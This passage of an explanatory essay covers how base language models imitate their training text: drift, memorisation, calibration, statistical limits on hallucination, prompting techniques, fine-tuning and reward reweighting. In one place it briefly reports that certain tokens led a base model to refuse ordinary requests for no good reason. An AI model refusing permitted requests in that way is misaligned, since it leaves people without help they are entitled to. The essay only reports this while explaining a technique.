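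Repetition probably sustains itself in the same way as a list of questions. A real page that repeats a line five times, such as a damaged file or a badly extracted menu, has a good chance of repeating it again. Top-p can then make the loop permanent, because once every token in the phrase has a probability above 0.9, the program discards all the alternatives. With plain sampling at temperature 1, the program would eventually leave the loop.

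Low temperatures have a similar effect. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) report in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* that the base model davinci-002 tended to repeat sentences at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the typical problem for the models they tested was instead a gradual drift away from the prompt's topic, style or even language.

### Why long texts drift

In training, a model predicts each token from the preceding text of a real document, but when it generates text, it has to continue its own writing, including any mistakes. Suppose that 1% of the tokens it samples are ones that no human writer would have used there. After 500 tokens, the chance that the text contains at least one of them is over 99%. The model then has to continue a kind of passage that was rare in training, so its predictions are likely to be worse, which makes another odd token more likely.

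Researchers can measure how closely a model's writing matches its training text by tracking the entropy of the model's predictions at each position. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) measured this entropy for GPT-2 and for an LSTM, an older kind of network. If a model matched its training text, the entropy would stay level as the text got longer, but in both models it rose, which means the text became less and less predictable to the model writing it.

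The 2025 study of entropy calibration finds that the problem persists in newer models. The measured entropy of generated text climbs from beginning to end, while that of human text stays about the same. On two of the collections, WikiText and WritingPrompts, the entropy of generated text grew about as fast for larger models as for smaller ones.

This is compatible with the finding that entropy and loss track each other in the OLMo 2 models, because that comparison used prefixes from real pre-training text. It tested whether the model was right about the next token after something a person wrote. A model can pass that test and still do badly after 2,000 tokens of its own output.

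Theory offers little reassurance here. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives a bound on how far the entropy of a model's own text can differ from its loss on real text:

difference ≤ √(2ε(T + 1)) × (T log M + log(1/ε))

Here T is the length of the text in tokens, M is the size of the vocabulary, and ε is the model's error per token. T log M is the highest entropy a text of this length can have, reached when every token is equally likely at every step. The bound stops being useful once the square root reaches 1, which happens at about 50 tokens if ε is 0.01. Beyond that length, the bound does not rule out a model that predicts real text very well but writes random tokens when generating text on its own. Actual models are far better than this worst case, but the bound can't show that, so the evidence has to come from the text they generate.

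### Reciting a page

A model's writing can also match its training text too closely. In *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*, Karpathy pasted the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on zebras into the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and the model recited the article from memory. He checked several places in the output and found that it still followed the original, although he expected it to stray eventually. He attributed the recitation to repeated training on Wikipedia, and guessed that the model had been trained on this article about ten times.

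Reproducing a page word for word requires extremely confident predictions. If the model gave each correct token a probability of 99%, it would have a 0.6% chance of getting 512 tokens in a row right by sampling. At 99.9%, the chance would be 60%. Even then, the model would choose a different token about once every thousand tokens, so its text would eventually stop matching the page.

Whether this counts as a failure of imitation depends on what the model is supposed to match. If the target is the training documents themselves, the model did well, because only one of them, copies aside, is likely to begin with that sentence, and the correct continuation is the rest of that article. If the target is all the encyclopedia articles that somebody might have written, the model gives that continuation far too much probability, since another author could have continued differently.

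Developers want a model to match the general patterns of its training text, because a model that could only reproduce its training documents would be useless for anything new. But the training loss also rewards reproducing a page word for word, and more so the more often the page appears. Most pages appear only once or a few times, so the model is much less likely to reproduce them.

### Continuing human texts

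Milička and colleagues compared models with human writers by having the models continue texts that people had written. The texts came from BE21, a collection of 500 samples of British English in many genres, from news reports to romance novels. The first 500 words of each sample were the prompt, and the remaining 1,500 or so were the human continuation. Base models received only the prompt, while post-trained models also needed an instruction to continue it.

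The resulting collection, AI Brown, contains about 27 million tokens of generated English. It includes texts from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B at temperature 1 only, and from the post-trained version at temperatures 0 and 1.

The same group's *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* compares styles with a method from linguistics. A program counts 67 grammatical features, such as past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, and combines those that tend to occur together into six scales. One scale runs from conversational to informational writing, and another measures how much a text resembles a story. The benchmark then calculates how far a model's continuations differ from the human ones on each scale.

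Human texts are not perfectly consistent either. In BE21, the second part of a sample is on average less conversational than the first, so the researchers used the variation between the two parts as their baseline.

Of the models tested, the Llama base model came closest to the human texts. Overall, its texts differed from the human ones about as much as the second part of a human text differs from the first. The older davinci-002 also did well, although its texts differed measurably from the human ones on three of the six scales. Most models wrote in a more informational style than the human authors and left less for the reader to infer from the situation. The post-trained version of Llama failed completely on some of the texts.

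One prompt came from a memoir in which the author reflects on the word "hope". The Llama base model continued in the same plain, slightly anxious voice and moved on to a doctor's remark about hope saving patients. GPT-4.5 used many adjectives and introduced a husband called Derek who had caught a virus.

Individual phrases also show the difference. "Testament to" occurs 7 times per million words in the human texts and 222 times per million in AI Brown. The excess comes mainly from post-trained models, while the base models use the phrase rarely or not at all. A base model that matches its training text should use a phrase about as often as people do.

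These results are probably the best direct evidence that a large base model can match human style, but they have limits. A 500-word prompt helps the model a lot, so we can learn little from the test about how well it would choose a style by itself. The score averages differences in both directions, so a model that was too formal in half of the texts and too casual in the other half could still do well. And the scales measure grammar, which can be ordinary even in a passage that makes no sense or gets every fact wrong.

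The match also depends on the language. The group repeated the experiment in Czech and named the resulting collection AI Koditex. Neither version of Llama 3.1 405B produced usable Czech, and davinci-002 wrote what the researchers compared to nonsense poetry. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had a larger shift than almost every model had in English. Czech was presumably a very small part of most of these models' training text, so a good match in English does not carry over to languages that the developers' filters mostly removed.

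Temperature had no systematic effect on the style scores, but it did affect vocabulary. With one exception in Czech, each model's vocabulary was at least as varied at temperature 1 as at temperature 0.

### Do the probabilities match the frequencies?

Another way to test a model is to check whether its probabilities are calibrated, meaning that things it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Calibration is a weaker requirement than matching the training distribution. For example, a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated in a place where it rains on 30% of days, even though the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

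Base models are usually well calibrated when predicting single tokens. Multiple-choice questions are a convenient test because the next token is the whole answer. OpenAI found that the pre-trained version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so.

Longer answers are harder to test because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but consist of different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) put each question after five worked examples, sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. They then checked whether the most common answer was correct about 70% of the time for questions with that confidence.

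They ran more than 650 such experiments on trivia and mathematics, using models of up to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families.

| Model and type of answer | Result |
|---|---|
| Base model, a word or a sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base model, reasoning before a maths answer | Not confident enough |
| Post-trained model | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |

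Model size made little difference to how well confidence matched accuracy. Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were wrong far more often than large ones, but their confidence was correspondingly lower.

The training task includes no explicit measure of confidence in an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss with a simple adjustment. Suppose a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Changing 70% to 60% in all such cases would lower the loss by about 0.02 nats per question. Pre-training should make improvements this simple. The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated, in their sense, exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They do not fully prove that training makes every such adjustment that is easy to learn, but present this as a plausible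 assumption.

To make the adjustment, the network must be able to estimate its answer before it writes the first token. It can do this for the capital of France but not for a problem that takes 20 lines of working, which would explain the second row of the table. The most common answer after reasoning was almost always right on the easier maths problems, but many individual attempts reached a different answer, so the confidence was too low.

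The explanation also predicts which kinds of post-training harm calibration. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, a version trained to predict example conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on preferences between answers did not. Only the training on conversations used the same loss as pre-training.

These tests compare the model's confidence with the truth, while the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text. The five worked examples make the prompt look like an answer key, where the text is usually correct, so the text the model predicts is more likely to be true.

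### Why true training text can still lead to false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a base model trained only on true documents would still write some false ones. Their argument is purely statistical and applies to any method of fitting a model to a distribution of text.

Birthdays are their main example. Some people's birthdays, such as Einstein's, appear on many pages. Others appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and most never appear. The dates follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a date that isn't in its training text. But it learns that a certain type of sentence gives a name and then a date. If it writes such sentences about unfamiliar people as often as its training text does, it has to invent the dates, and it will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

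How often this happens depends on how much the training text leaves out. Alan Turing estimated quantities of this kind using the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once. If a collection has ten birthday statements, eight about Einstein and two about other people mentioned once each, the estimated chance that the next statement concerns somebody new is 2/10, or 20%. Kalai and colleagues call this share the singleton rate, and conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

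The full theorem subtracts several corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the number of wrong answers to each question, or the smallest such number if it varies. For birthdays, E is 364. N is the number of training examples of this kind, and δ measures miscalibration. The table shows the result for a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model.

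| Training examples (N) | Sample-size correction | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 19.3% |

The 20% figure is therefore accurate only for large collections. It is also close to the best a calibrated model can do, because the researchers describe a method whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

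A more general result covers errors of every kind. It compares writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given text is valid. Let 𝓥 be the set of valid texts and 𝓔 the set of plausible but false ones, with |𝓥| and |𝓔| for their sizes. Any language model can serve as a judge: call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|𝓔|, and false otherwise. Test this judge on a mixture, half of it drawn from the training distribution and half drawn evenly from the false texts. Then

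error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |𝓥|/|𝓔| − δ

The proof bounds the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. When the judge accepts a false text, that text has a probability above 1/|𝓔|, so the model must write accepted false texts at least as often as the judge accepts a random false one. When the judge rejects a valid text, that text is at or below the threshold. If this happens often, a calibrated model must also write texts in that range about that often. Calibration is measured here by δ, the difference between how often the model writes texts above the threshold and how often they occur in the training distribution. The valid texts in the lower range have a total probability of at most |𝓥|/|𝓔|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|𝓔|, and the rest of what the model writes there is false. Adding the two parts gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because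 each half of the test counts for only half of the judge's error rate.

Unlearnable facts raise the judge's error rate, and so does a model that is too simple. The researchers give the example of a model that predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" by "his mind", but the model makes the same prediction for both because both end in "out of". If the two openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on.

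The theorem applies to calibrated models that have learned from a limited sample, which describes base models fairly well. A model that matched an error-free training distribution exactly, however, would make no errors, since it would never write anything the distribution did not contain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such a match would need a prohibitive amount of data.

A model that only recited its training documents would also avoid errors, because it would never write anything new. The bound allows for this through δ. Suppose there are far more possible falsehoods than training documents, and 20% of new documents from the same source would not be in the training set. The reciting model gives every text it can write a probability above the threshold, so these texts make up 100% of its output but only 80% of new documents. Its δ is the difference, 0.2, which cancels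 a singleton rate of 20%. The model would have an infinite loss on the first document it had not memorised.

More training data reduces errors about a particular kind of fact only if it covers that kind more completely. Adding a billion web pages reduces errors about birthdays if the pages fill in missing birthdays, but they may also mention many new people once. The objection that more data might solve the problem goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of that paper's bounds weakens as the training collection grows, and eventually no longer guarantees any errors. This might suggest that a large enough collection would prevent them, but *Innovation* also proves a stronger result on when such errors must occur.

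The strict assumptions mostly make the result conservative. The researchers assume that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be stated in only one way, and that the prompts come from the same distribution as in training. They expect more errors when any of these assumptions fails. Sorting answers into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is also a simplification, because a biography with one wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

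The result still allows for language models that don't make things up. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would be one, but it would be a very poor model of text. Post-training can move a base model in that direction by making it decline more often, which also makes it somewhat less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues think post-training does this less than it could because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance.

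For a calibrated base model, repeated sampling can expose an invented fact. If the model has no information about a date, it spreads its probability over many dates, so the samples will disagree. Even a post-trained model can behave this way. When asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates.

Falsehoods copied from the training text are harder to catch by comparing samples. If most pages on a subject repeat the same myth, the samples will agree with each other, and the model will be imitating its sources accurately.

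## How can a base model be made to answer?

A user can get a base model to answer by writing the beginning of a document in which an answer would come next. A developer can instead train the model further, so that an answer becomes the likely continuation of an ordinary question.

### Writing the start of the right document

QSTN's *Using Base Models*, a guide to running surveys on language models, gives an example with Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The prompt asks what one would most enjoy doing on a quiet afternoon and lists four options, A to D. The model continued with a remark about each option being answered by a percentage, as if it were describing the survey. The guide then adds "Answer: (" to the end of the prompt. A letter is almost the only sensible text after that bracket, and the model wrote A. In a separate run that allowed only the four letters, A had a probability of 66%, B 23%, D 6% and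 C 5%.

Karpathy uses the same approach in *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. To find out what the base version of Llama 3.1 405B had learned about Paris, he wrote the first line of a top-ten list of landmarks, and the model filled in the list. To get a translation, he wrote ten English words, each followed by a colon and its Korean equivalent, and ended with "teacher:". The model supplied the correct Korean word. This is called a few-shot prompt because it gives the model a few worked examples before the one it has to complete.

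Hewitt applies the method to the question about Columbia University. The new prompt first asks when Harvard was founded, gives a year, and only then asks about Columbia. Another question, or a remark about having long wondered, no longer fits the pattern, so the examples reduce the entropy of the possible outputs. (The notes date Harvard to 1640 instead of 1636, but even a wrong year shows what form the answer should take.)

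The earlier worked example suggests how strong the effect can be. In that example, an answer followed one bare question about 18% of the time. Suppose the prompt now has one answered question before the new one, and that a further question follows an answer on 90% of question lists and pages with answers, but on only 10% of articles and forum posts. The probability that the page is one with answers rises from 10% to 84%, and the chance that an answer comes next rises to 77%. With two answered questions, that chance is 90%, the maximum in this example.

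### A transcript and its invented next turn

A prompt written as a conversation with someone who answers questions suits almost any request. Karpathy had ChatGPT write such a prompt for Llama. It describes a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable, helpful AI assistant, then gives several exchanges with each speaker labeled. He said the description alone is not enough and the sample exchanges make the prompt work much better. A page that opens with that description could go on to discuss AI assistants in general, but after a few exchanges it is almost certainly a transcript.

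This prompt got Llama to explain why the sky is blue. After answering, Llama wrote the human's label again and made up the next question.

When the prompt is a dialogue, a base model predicts both speakers' lines, because nothing in it reserves the human's lines for the actual user. Each answer in the prompt is followed by another line from the human, so once the assistant's answer is complete, the human's label is by far the most likely next text.

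The usual remedy is a stop rule, which ends sampling when the model produces a certain string. In a transcript, that string is the label that marks the human's turn. The program then adds the real user's next message under the label and samples again. The user sees a chat, although the model is still continuing one long document. QSTN applies a stop rule to a single answer, opening it with two angle brackets and ending sampling at the two that close it.

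A stop rule works only if the string appears right after the answer and not within it. The program would cut short an answer that quoted a dialogue with the same labels, and would fail to stop if the model gave the next speaker a different label.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tested how well a fixed prompt of this kind works. Their prompt, URIAL, totals 1,011 tokens and contains general instructions for an assistant and three sample answers. They wrote the answers in ChatGPT's style, with an engaging opening, a detailed list where the question suited one, and a short summary. One answer, to a question about how to torture a friend who stole money, comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

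GPT-4 rated the replies to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and engagement. ChatGPT rated the safety of the replies to 200 harmful requests. The table shows the average scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Base model | With a simple template | With URIAL | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
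| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

With plainly written examples, Llama-2-7B scored only 3.18, so much of the gain came from the style of URIAL's answers and its instructions. The raters probably liked that style, which helps URIAL in this comparison. Lin and colleagues say training may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

The prompt also worked better than training in some cases. With URIAL, the Mistral base model correctly answered that Facebook's parent company had changed its name to Meta, while the post-trained version answered that the name had not changed.

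### What do the examples contribute?

Xie and colleagues explain few-shot prompting as inference about a hidden property of the document. In one of their examples, the prompt says that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". The examples contain no information about Curie, but they make a nationality more likely to come next than an occupation.

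"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" describes networks trained on an artificial dataset of 1,000 documents with five hidden concepts. The networks became more accurate as the prompts contained more examples and as each example got longer, but they failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training data. On this account, examples can select a kind of document the model has already learned, but they can't teach it a new one.

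The small networks also reproduced some oddities of GPT-3. Reordering four examples could change the accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. In some settings, accuracy was higher with no examples in the prompt than with a few. The researchers think the unusual structure of a few-shot prompt initially interfered with the networks' predictions.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) raised a difficulty for any theory in which the model learns a task from the examples. They tested 12 models, including GPT-3, on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, usually with 16 examples in the prompt. When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice tasks.

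Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the example sentences with unrelated text lowered the scores of most of the models tested by 3 to 16 points. When models had to produce the label, using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points. With either the labels or the sentences removed, the models scored about as low as they did with no examples, or lower. The examples therefore seem to help mainly by showing the kind of text to expect, the possible labels and the layout.

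These results fit the hidden-document theory better than they may seem to. In a task with two labels, ordinary documents might have the right label 90% of the time, and the main alternative would be a kind of document with the labels reversed. Random labels are right about half the time, so they aren't evidence for either kind, and the model should assume the ordinary kind because it is much more common. Xie and colleagues also prove that the inputs provide evidence about the kind of document, so real film reviews with random verdicts still look like a list of reviews with verdicts.

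Results with only wrong labels are harder to explain. Each wrong label multiplies the odds of a reversed document by 9, so 16 of them multiply the odds by nearly 2 quadrillion. A perfect reasoner would start reversing its answers unless such documents were even rarer than that. But Min and colleagues found that prompts with only wrong labels still beat prompts with no examples. GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10% of its performance on classification tasks and kept 97% of the benefit of the examples on multiple-choice tasks. Perhaps the training text contains almost no reversed documents. The theorem would then not apply, because it assumes that the right kind of document occurs in that text.

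Later work has shown that labels matter more in some cases. Kim and colleagues (2022), cited by Min and colleagues, found that reversing the labels substantially lowers classification performance. Min and colleagues also report that random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial sentences, and suggest that models may depend more on correct labels in artificial tasks.

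*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a version of the Bayesian account in which each hidden concept is a topic, and calls what the account explains "skill recognition". According to *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, Panwar and colleagues (2024) tested the account on linear and nonlinear functions, and Bigelow and colleagues (2024) modelled the concepts that different prompts evoke in large language models. "Recognition" seems the right word for Karpathy's translation prompt, since Llama had presumably learned some Korean in pre-training, but it is less convincing when a model picks up a rule that no training document follows.

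### Naming the source

Examples identify the kind of document indirectly. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models to respond to a direct statement of the source. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's domain name before each document. They left the names out of the loss, so the model learned to predict a page from its source but not to predict the source. For the last 10%, they removed the names so that the model would also work without them. A model trained with the names throughout averaged 50.3 when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinarily trained model.

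The main model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline. It averaged 56.7 on ten tests, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens.

The researchers then put different website names in front of the test questions, with no worked examples. The table shows the percentage of questions the same model answered correctly.

| Website named in the prompt | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (science) |
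|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan's message boards | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

Changing the named source from 4chan to Fact Monster raised the score on CommonsenseQA by 7.3 points. A base model's accuracy on a question therefore depends partly on where the question seems to come from, as the mixture formula implies.

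The prompt can name a website that does not exist. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable one for each of the ten tests, such as a "fact quiz master" site. With five worked examples in the prompt, these names raised the new model's average score by 0.5 points and the ordinary model's by 0.1. They trained only one model for each set-up, so such small differences are less certain than the ones in the table.

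They also sampled 4,096 short texts from each model, with and without Wikipedia's name at the start. A classifier rated the texts with the name as less toxic, even those from the ordinary model, but the reduction was larger for the model trained with website names.

In another version, the researchers replaced every website's name with a random string. The model's average was still 56.7, so the gain in training seems to come from marking which documents belong together rather than from what the names mean. The meaning should matter more for steering, because a user could hardly invent a helpful source for a model trained with random strings in place of names.

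### Fine-tuning on conversations

Long prompts are expensive because the model has to process the examples as well as the request. As Hewitt explains, fine-tuning avoids this cost by building the behaviour into the parameters. It uses the same kind of loss as pre-training, but on conversations, and often counts only the tokens of the reply:

loss = −(1/k) × Σ log p(responseᵢ | instructionᵢ)

Here k is the number of conversations. The model must now match the distribution of an assistant's replies to instructions, and Karpathy says it adjusts very quickly.

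The chat template puts markers before every reply in the fine-tuning data. These markers may never have appeared in the pre-training data, so the model can learn to write replies after them without changing its predictions for web pages very much. If the fine-tuning data also has an end token after each reply, the model learns to stop there instead of inventing the user's next message.

Lin and colleagues measured how much post-training changes a model's choice of tokens. They had post-trained models answer 1,000 requests, always taking the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the token the post-trained model had chosen. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time.

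The tokens that the base model ranked lower were mostly related to style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". But in an answer about dogs, "Chihuahua" and the details of its size were the base model's first choices too. The two models differed most at the start of a reply. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports the same pattern and gives an example in which opening with "To find" leads to an organised, step-by-step solution.

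The 77.7% figure makes the two models look more alike than they are. The base model was always given the post-trained model's preceding words, and on its own it might have continued differently after the first difference. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess. A weak program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but knowing which of the other moves to change, and how, could still be very hard.

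### How little training is enough?

Hewitt and colleagues tested how little it takes to make a base model follow instructions. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,030 replies but left the instructions blank, so the models could learn what good replies look like but not which reply belongs to which instruction. In the second, they trained models on instructions and replies of a single kind, such as poems. In the third, they did no training and instead adjusted the base model's probabilities with three hand-written rules.

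A language model compared the results with the replies of a normally instruction-tuned model. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Replies without instructions | 43.3% |
| School maths problems only | 23.7% |
| Poems only | 22.9% |
| Python code only | 16.9% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% |
| Three rules, no training | 24.4% |

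The first result suggests that the base model could already match replies to requests. Hewitt and colleagues checked this by comparing the probability of the right reply to an instruction with that of a good reply to a different instruction. The base model gave the right reply the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned model. Both probabilities can be tiny, so a base model with this ability may still write another question. Training on replies makes replies in general more likely, and the base model already usually gives the right one a higher probability than the others.

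Most of the models trained on narrow tasks kept to their task only when the request resembled it. When asked how US states got their names, the recipe model began with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists in its training data, but then gave a somewhat coherent answer. The maths model often answered other requests in ordinary prose and then added the marker for a final numerical answer. The chess model, however, wrote chess games whatever the request was.

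The three rules make the end token more likely as the reply gets longer, discourage repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. Some of these tokens, such as "I" and "We", had often led the base model to refuse for no good reason. Each rule gives every token a score. The program multiplies the base model's probability for each token by e raised to the token's total score, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. A score of 4 multiplies a token's odds by about 55 relative to a token with a score of 0. Leaving out any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

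Llama 2's pre-training text may have included instruction data, which would make the results less surprising. The researchers therefore repeated the training experiments with an early OLMo model whose developers had not deliberately included such data. Training on replies alone raised the OLMo model's win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%.

### Is the change only shallow?

These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after getting good results from fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later training teaches it which format to use with people.

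In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong because post-training now does much more than set a style. One example is the long reasoning that models write before answering. Another is a model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 in its second version, with nearly all of the pre-training unchanged. Lambert still thinks much of post-training draws out what a base model makes possible, but that this involves more than choosing a format.

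Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the original hypothesis never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics have argued that if a base model already had an ability, a little fine-tuning should bring out all of it, yet performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. The paper instead considers how long a program must be to get strong performance from a model. By this measure, strong performance from SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 7B was already possible after pre-training, but post-training made the necessary programs much shorter.

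*Represented but misread* (2026) finds a different limit to the hypothesis by looking inside the networks. In some models, including Gemma 3, the hypothesis held for how they represented the text, but after post-training they had less information available at the position where they answer. Post-training can therefore affect how a model uses its knowledge, sometimes for the worse.

The evidence that a base model needs only a shallow change is strongest for getting it to answer at all, which three examples or a thousand replies can do. The evidence is much weaker for difficult mathematics or long tasks, where developers use far more training and see large gains.

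### Rewards as a reweighting

Fine-tuning needs examples of good replies, while reinforcement learning needs only a way to score them. The reward for a reply y, written r(y), can come from a program or from another model. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The aim is then to find the distribution p that maximises

average reward − β × KL(p ‖ p_base)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The starting model, here p_base, is often one that has already been fine-tuned on conversations. The best possible distribution is

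p_new(y) = p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

so p_new ∝ p_base × exp(reward/β). Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, rewrite the objective as

−β × Σ p(y) log [p(y) / (p_base(y) × exp(r(y)/β))] = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ p_new)

The first term on the right does not depend on p, and the divergence in the second is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, that is, when p equals p_new.

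In the earlier worked example, a correct answer directly followed a bare question 17% of the time. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. The last column shows the same reward applied to an answer that the starting model gives once in a million attempts.

| β | Multiplier, exp(1/β) | Correct answer, 17% at first | Correct answer, one in a million at first |
|---|---|---|---|
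| 1 | 2.7 | 36% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 60% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 97% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.98% | 2.2% |

With β at 0.2, the model would go from rarely answering to almost always answering correctly, but the one-in-a-million answer would still be very rare. An answer with zero probability would stay at zero. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) likewise says that reward training held close to the base model may only amplify behaviour the model can already produce. It adds that fine-tuning can go further if the examples are good enough, because they can show the model something it would not have written itself.

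A weaker penalty allows larger changes, but training can reward only the replies that the model writes, and the model would need about a million attempts to produce the rare answer once. A prompt that makes good attempts more common at the start of training can therefore help a lot, which is one reason templates mattered in the experiments with Qwen models.

Hewitt and colleagues' three rules have the same mathematical form, except that they score single tokens and the reward applies to a whole reply.

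### Settling on a topic

The formula also implies that replies with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. If people write about many foods and a reply about any of them earns the same reward, the new model should mention as wide a range of foods as the old one, but post-trained models tend to mention a narrower range.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a base model and its post-trained version eight open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. They sampled 50 continuations of each at temperature 1. For all eight prompts, the post-trained model produced its most common topic more often than the base model did and covered fewer topics.

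One possible reason, based on the formula, is that a small difference in reward can have a large effect when β is small. If replies about pizza scored 0.2 higher than replies about haggis and β were 0.1, the odds of pizza against haggis would rise by a factor of 7.4. Training may also fail to reach the ideal distribution, or the fine-tuning data may have favoured certain topics from the start.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found evidence that the post-trained model settles on a topic before it writes the first word. When they started its reply with words such as "Haggis is", the model was less certain about the following text if the user had asked about any food than if the user had asked about haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because its topic was still open and the opening words narrowed it down.

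In another test, researchers asked the post-trained model whether someone else had written the start of its answer. Nobody had, but the researchers had replaced the network's stored values for the user's open-ended message with values from a message about a specific topic. In all eight subject areas, this replacement could make the model wrongly answer yes. This suggests that the model stores its intended topic while it reads the request and can later compare the answer with that topic.

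How much post-training narrows a model's predictions depends strongly on context. When the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own chat replies, the median entropy of its next-token predictions was 0.02 nats, meaning one token had a probability of over 99%. On ordinary web text without a chat template, the median was 1.74 nats, so the model still spread its predictions widely.

The researchers also compared how certain each model was when reading its own replies and those of other models. The base version of OLMo 3 32B was almost equally certain about both. After fine-tuning on conversations, the model was more certain about its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between replies extended this effect to text outside that turn, and reinforcement learning made it larger.

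## Does the model imitate documents, their authors or something else?

Training rewards a model for predicting text like its training text, but most prompts that people write are new. Karpathy, for example, prompted Llama 3.1 405B with a passage about the 2024 US election, which its training data didn't cover. The model named Mike Pence as Donald Trump's running mate in one sample and Ron DeSantis in the next. *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* calls each sample a possible "parallel universe" and the model's best guess. The model could not have copied either sample from a report on that election, so it isn't obvious what it was imitating.

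Some researchers think that a base model imitates only text. Others think that it imitates the people who write text, or the characters who appear in it. These views mostly predict the same continuation for a prompt that closely resembles a training document, but their predictions could differ for new prompts.

### No right answer for a new prompt

The training loss is a weighted sum over prefixes:

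loss = Σₓ f(x) × L(x)

Here f(x) is the share of positions in the training text that have the prefix x, and L(x) is the average loss on the token that follows it. If a prompt never occurs in training, f(x) is zero, and the model's predictions after that prompt don't affect the loss. Two models could have the same training loss even if one continues the election passage with Pence and the other with gibberish.

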